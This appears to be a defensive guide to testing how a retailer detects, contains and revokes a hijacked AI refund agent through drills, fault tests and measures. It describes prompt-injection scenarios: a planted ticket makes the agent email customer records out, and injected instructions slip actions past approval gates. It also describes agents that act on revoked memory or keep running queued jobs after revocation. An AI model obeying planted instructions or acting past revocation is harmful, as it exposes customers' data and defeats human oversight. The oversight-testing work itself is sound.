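Before letting a new rule cut off agents, the retailer can run it in alert-only mode, where the rule records each revocation it would have made but leaves the agent working. An analyst then decides which of these would have been mistakes. If an agent triggers three alerts in an hour, they count as one revocation, because a real revocation would have stopped the agent after the first alert.

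Suppose the trial covers all thirty copies of the refund agent for four weeks, or 840 agent-days (one agent-day is one copy working for one day). The rule would have cut off five harmless copies:

5 / 840 × 1,000 ≈ 6 false revocations per thousand agent-days

At the costs assumed earlier, those five mistakes would have cost €10,000 with full revocation, but €500 if the rule had suspended only mail and bulk reads.

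The trial should include a busy period such as a sale, when false alarms are most likely. The trial cannot show how the harness or other systems would respond to a real revocation, or how many attacks the rule missed.

### Does a stop command stop the agent?

To test stop commands, Khan wrote small programs for six open-source agent frameworks, without using a language model, and decided before each run what would count as a failure. He judged each action at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo it. Each test could therefore only pass or fail, and nobody could reinterpret a failure afterwards.

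Five of the frameworks had an approval gate that paused the agent before a sensitive action. In all five, if the agent requested two actions in the same step, one could go ahead while the other waited for approval. A person who then rejected the plan was too late to stop the first action. In one framework, when the agent resumed after a pause, it repeated an action it had already completed.

With real models in control, the approval fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time, but injected instructions could reliably trigger it. A retailer that tested approvals only with ordinary tickets would probably have missed it. The test agent should request an email and a refund together, while an observer withholds approval and checks that neither takes effect.

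### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of actions recorded | Actions in the SIEM with the right agent ID, divided by actions the test agent attempted |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the first alert |
| Time to contain | From the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm |
| Effects after revocation | Number of actions that take effect after the SOC orders the revocation |
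| False revocations | Harmless agents cut off per thousand agent-days |
| Time to restore | From the revocation to the return of normal service |

Time to contain is the exposure window as measured in a test. Dehghantanha ends the measurement when an automatic switch or an operator contains the incident. If a team instead ends it when someone presses the button to revoke access, and the agent's token works for another hour, a slow containment would look fast.

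Dehghantanha asks for the slowest results as well as the median. Suppose nine drills contain the refund agent in four minutes each, and a tenth takes an hour because a service ignores the revocation event. The median is four minutes, but the slow drill loses 1,200 records, while the other nine lose 80 each, or 720 in total. Excluding the slow drill as a "failed test" would hide most of the loss.

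Short trials can also miss slow cases. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that limits the spread of one agent's faulty output to others. In pilot runs, 99% of its control commands took effect within 329 milliseconds at the slowest site, so the team planned for 400. In the main runs, this figure reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. Ten drills are too few to estimate the slowest 1% of cases, so the retailer should report its slowest drill.

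Tests that measure revocation speed also need to count false revocations. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action after about four steps, when it had investigated only 27% of the episode. Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest rate of false positives.

### A drill for the refund agent

A full drill tests people as well as software. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls it a stand-down drill, in which an organisation checks that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is no longer acting. The article argues that agents must be tested as a team, because separate tests can miss what they do together.

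For its drill, the retailer starts a thirty-first copy of the refund agent with its own identity and its own mail sub-agent. A script supplies the model's replies so that the theft always happens. Everything else is real, except that the gateway restricts the copy to invented customers and its refunds go to a test account.

Three observers take part. One watches the database, the outside mailbox and the test account without using the SIEM. The second times the SOC's decisions. The third can cut the test machine off the network if the normal controls fail. The analyst on duty doesn't know when the drill will happen, but the head of operations does, so that nobody stops the real copies or reports a breach to the regulator.

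The drill might go like this:

1. At 10:01:00, the test agent obeys a planted ticket and starts reading 20 customer records a minute. It also queues a €1 refund for 10:30.
2. At 10:02:05, the sub-agent starts emailing the records to the outside mailbox in batches of 20.
3. At 10:05:00, the SIEM raises an alert. Three seconds later, the playbook suspends mail and bulk reads. The agent continues to look up single orders, which the suspension allows.
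4. At 10:13:00, the analyst revokes the identities of the agent and the sub-agent. Both keep trying to act.
5. The observers wait until after 10:30 to see whether the queued refund runs.
6. At 11:00, the agent's owner restores it with new credentials and gives it an ordinary ticket.

| Measure | Pass condition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions recorded | All | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | Fail |
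| Time to detect | Up to 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Pass |
| Time to contain | Up to 15 minutes | 29 minutes | Fail |
| Effects after revocation | None after ten seconds | One refund, at 10:30 | Fail |
| Real copies cut off | None | None | Pass |
| Time to restore | Up to 60 minutes | 47 minutes | Pass |

The analyst revoked access 12 minutes after the theft began, within the limit. Containment took 29 minutes because the queue ran the refund under its own account. If the observers had stopped watching after the revocation, they would have recorded a pass. The retailer now has to make the queue check the agent's grant before each job, find out why two records are missing, and repeat the drill.

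The ordinary ticket in step 6 tests the agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined agents that retrieved a policy from memory after someone had revoked it. In 62 runs, the first agent made an unsafe decision based on the old policy and wrote it in its journal. A second agent that read the journal repeated the decision in 42 of those runs, although it never saw the revoked policy. Filtering what the second agent read from its memory reduced this to 13. New credentials would have made no difference, so the retailer has to check what a restored agent does with its old notes.

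The timing of the alert also affects the result. Zhan and colleagues planted a faulty schedule in a smart-home system and tried blocking it at its source. No faulty lamp commands got through when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, but 13 did when it came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The retailer should therefore run the drill once with the alert coming before the sub-agent has received any records, and once with it coming later.

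### Fault tests

A drill on a normal day tests detection and revocation with the monitoring and identity systems working. Fault tests repeat the drill with one of those systems broken, preferably in a copy of the production environment, because disconnecting the real identity provider would stop legitimate work.

| Fault | What could go wrong | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The SIEM receives records ten minutes late | The rule searches a period whose records have not arrived | The rule still fires when they arrive, and a separate alert reports the delay |
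| The identity provider is unreachable | The analyst cannot disable the agent | The SOC blocks the agent at the gateway, and services refuse customer reads they cannot check |
| A revocation event arrives twice | The second copy cuts off an agent that the SOC has just restored | The receiver recognises the event's ID and ignores the repeat |
| A gateway's clock is five minutes slow | The bulk reads seem to come before the ticket, so the rule does not connect them | The SIEM reports the gap between event time and arrival time |

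Even when the delayed SIEM passes its test, the delay gives the agent ten extra minutes, enough to read 200 more records. A limit at the gateway would reduce that number without waiting for an alert.

In the duplicate test, the second event should arrive after the agent's access has been restored. If it arrives just one second after the first, the agent is already cut off, so the test can't show whether the duplicate would wrongly revoke access again.

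Wrong clocks also affect tokens. A service whose clock is five minutes slow accepts a token for five minutes after it has expired, which at the thief's pace is enough time to take another 100 records. If the clock is fast, the service refuses tokens that are still valid and stops legitimate copies of the agent.

### How much a run of passes proves

If a drill fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with those passes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

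(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or about one drill in ten, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as three divided by the number of passes, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 passes, or nearly six years of weekly drills. An automated test agent that runs every hour would reach 300 passes in 13 days, but it tests only the software, not the analysts.

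Xiao and colleagues report no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but by the same rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The agent failed to complete 32 of those tasks, so some of them may have included little that could trigger a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that the drills resemble the real incident. Thirty drills on Tuesday mornings are weak evidence of how well detection and revocation would work on a Saturday night, when fewer people are at work.

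### Old attacks and new ones

Tests on known attacks overstate how well a system will do against new ones, because people often write the rules with the same attacks in mind. Xiao and colleagues wrote their rules from the risk categories in their test sets and detected over 90% of the incidents. When a language model wrote the rules from examples, detection for coding agents was 84.6%. Some of the model's rules were too narrow. One rule for a household robot mentioned a metal fork in a microwave, so it would have missed other dangerous objects.

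Human testers can improvise. IT Brew reports that in one project, testers at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time. This figure measures how easily people could mislead the agents, not whether a SOC would have noticed. But it suggests that someone who did not write the retailer's rules should design its test attacks. The retailer can also keep some attacks secret from the people who tune the detector and report the results of those attacks separately.

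Any test result goes out of date when the system changes.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model | Baselines and false alarms, on old tickets, then the test agent |
| Prompt | The same, with tickets that touch on the changed instructions |
| Tool | Arrival of the tool's records, lists of permitted tools, and whether revocation stops the tool |
| Permission | The full drill, including queued jobs and sub-agents |

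Teams should also run a new drill after changing the SIEM, identity provider or queue. Even without changes, a drill every few months gives new staff practice.

Dehghantanha suggests running tests automatically before each release and blocking the release if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points. He gives 100 trials per type of attack as an example. If the true rate is 10%, chance alone typically moves the result of 100 trials by three points, so this check would often block harmless releases. The check would need several thousand trials to detect such a small rise reliably.

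### Claims of readiness and measured results

There is little public evidence from timed drills with business agents, and no security agency appears to have published any. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on how companies and governments share information about AI incidents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports a tabletop exercise about a global attack by rogue agents, in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. Tabletop exercises can reveal disagreements about authority, but they cannot show how long a revocation takes because participants only discuss what they would do.

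Surveys are far more common, and most come from companies with something to sell. In *The AI Security Gap*, ISACA, a professional association, reports its own poll about AI systems in general. The European results are in Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk*. Okta, which sells identity systems, surveyed security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). IT Brew also quotes a survey by WanAware, a monitoring vendor. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, cites one by Kiteworks, which sells data security software.

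| Source | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Poll | 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly, and 56% don't know how long a halt would take |
| ISACA, Europe | Poll of over 600 professionals | 21% could halt an AI system within half an hour, and 59% don't know |
| Okta | Survey of 306 executives | 26% revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% cannot identify or stop a rogue agent |
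| WanAware | Survey of IT leaders | Nine in ten could root out rogue agents, but 26% could measure their impact within minutes |
| Kiteworks | Survey of 225 security leaders | 60% lack basic controls to stop an agent quickly |
| Xiao and colleagues | Laboratory measurement | 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident, then 11 to 26 to contain it and recover |
| Zhan and colleagues | Laboratory measurement | No faulty device command got through after the alert in the main tests |

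The survey answers are estimates by the people responsible for the controls. Okta reports that half of the companies with "advanced" controls revoke access within minutes, but the companies rated themselves, and Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls. ISACA polled a different group, but if few organisations test regularly, as its results suggest, many of those that claim to revoke access within minutes have probably never timed it.

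The laboratory times were measured on a much easier problem than the retailer's. Xiao and colleagues timed their system from when a rule began its check, which leaves out the time needed to collect records and wake an analyst. They say their times are not comparable with those for whole security breaches, which are often days or months. Their system also relies on the agent to recognise and repair its own incident, which a SOC could not trust a hijacked refund agent to do. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the system received a ready-made alert, and every action had to pass through its controls. The retailer has to create both conditions before it can expect similar results.
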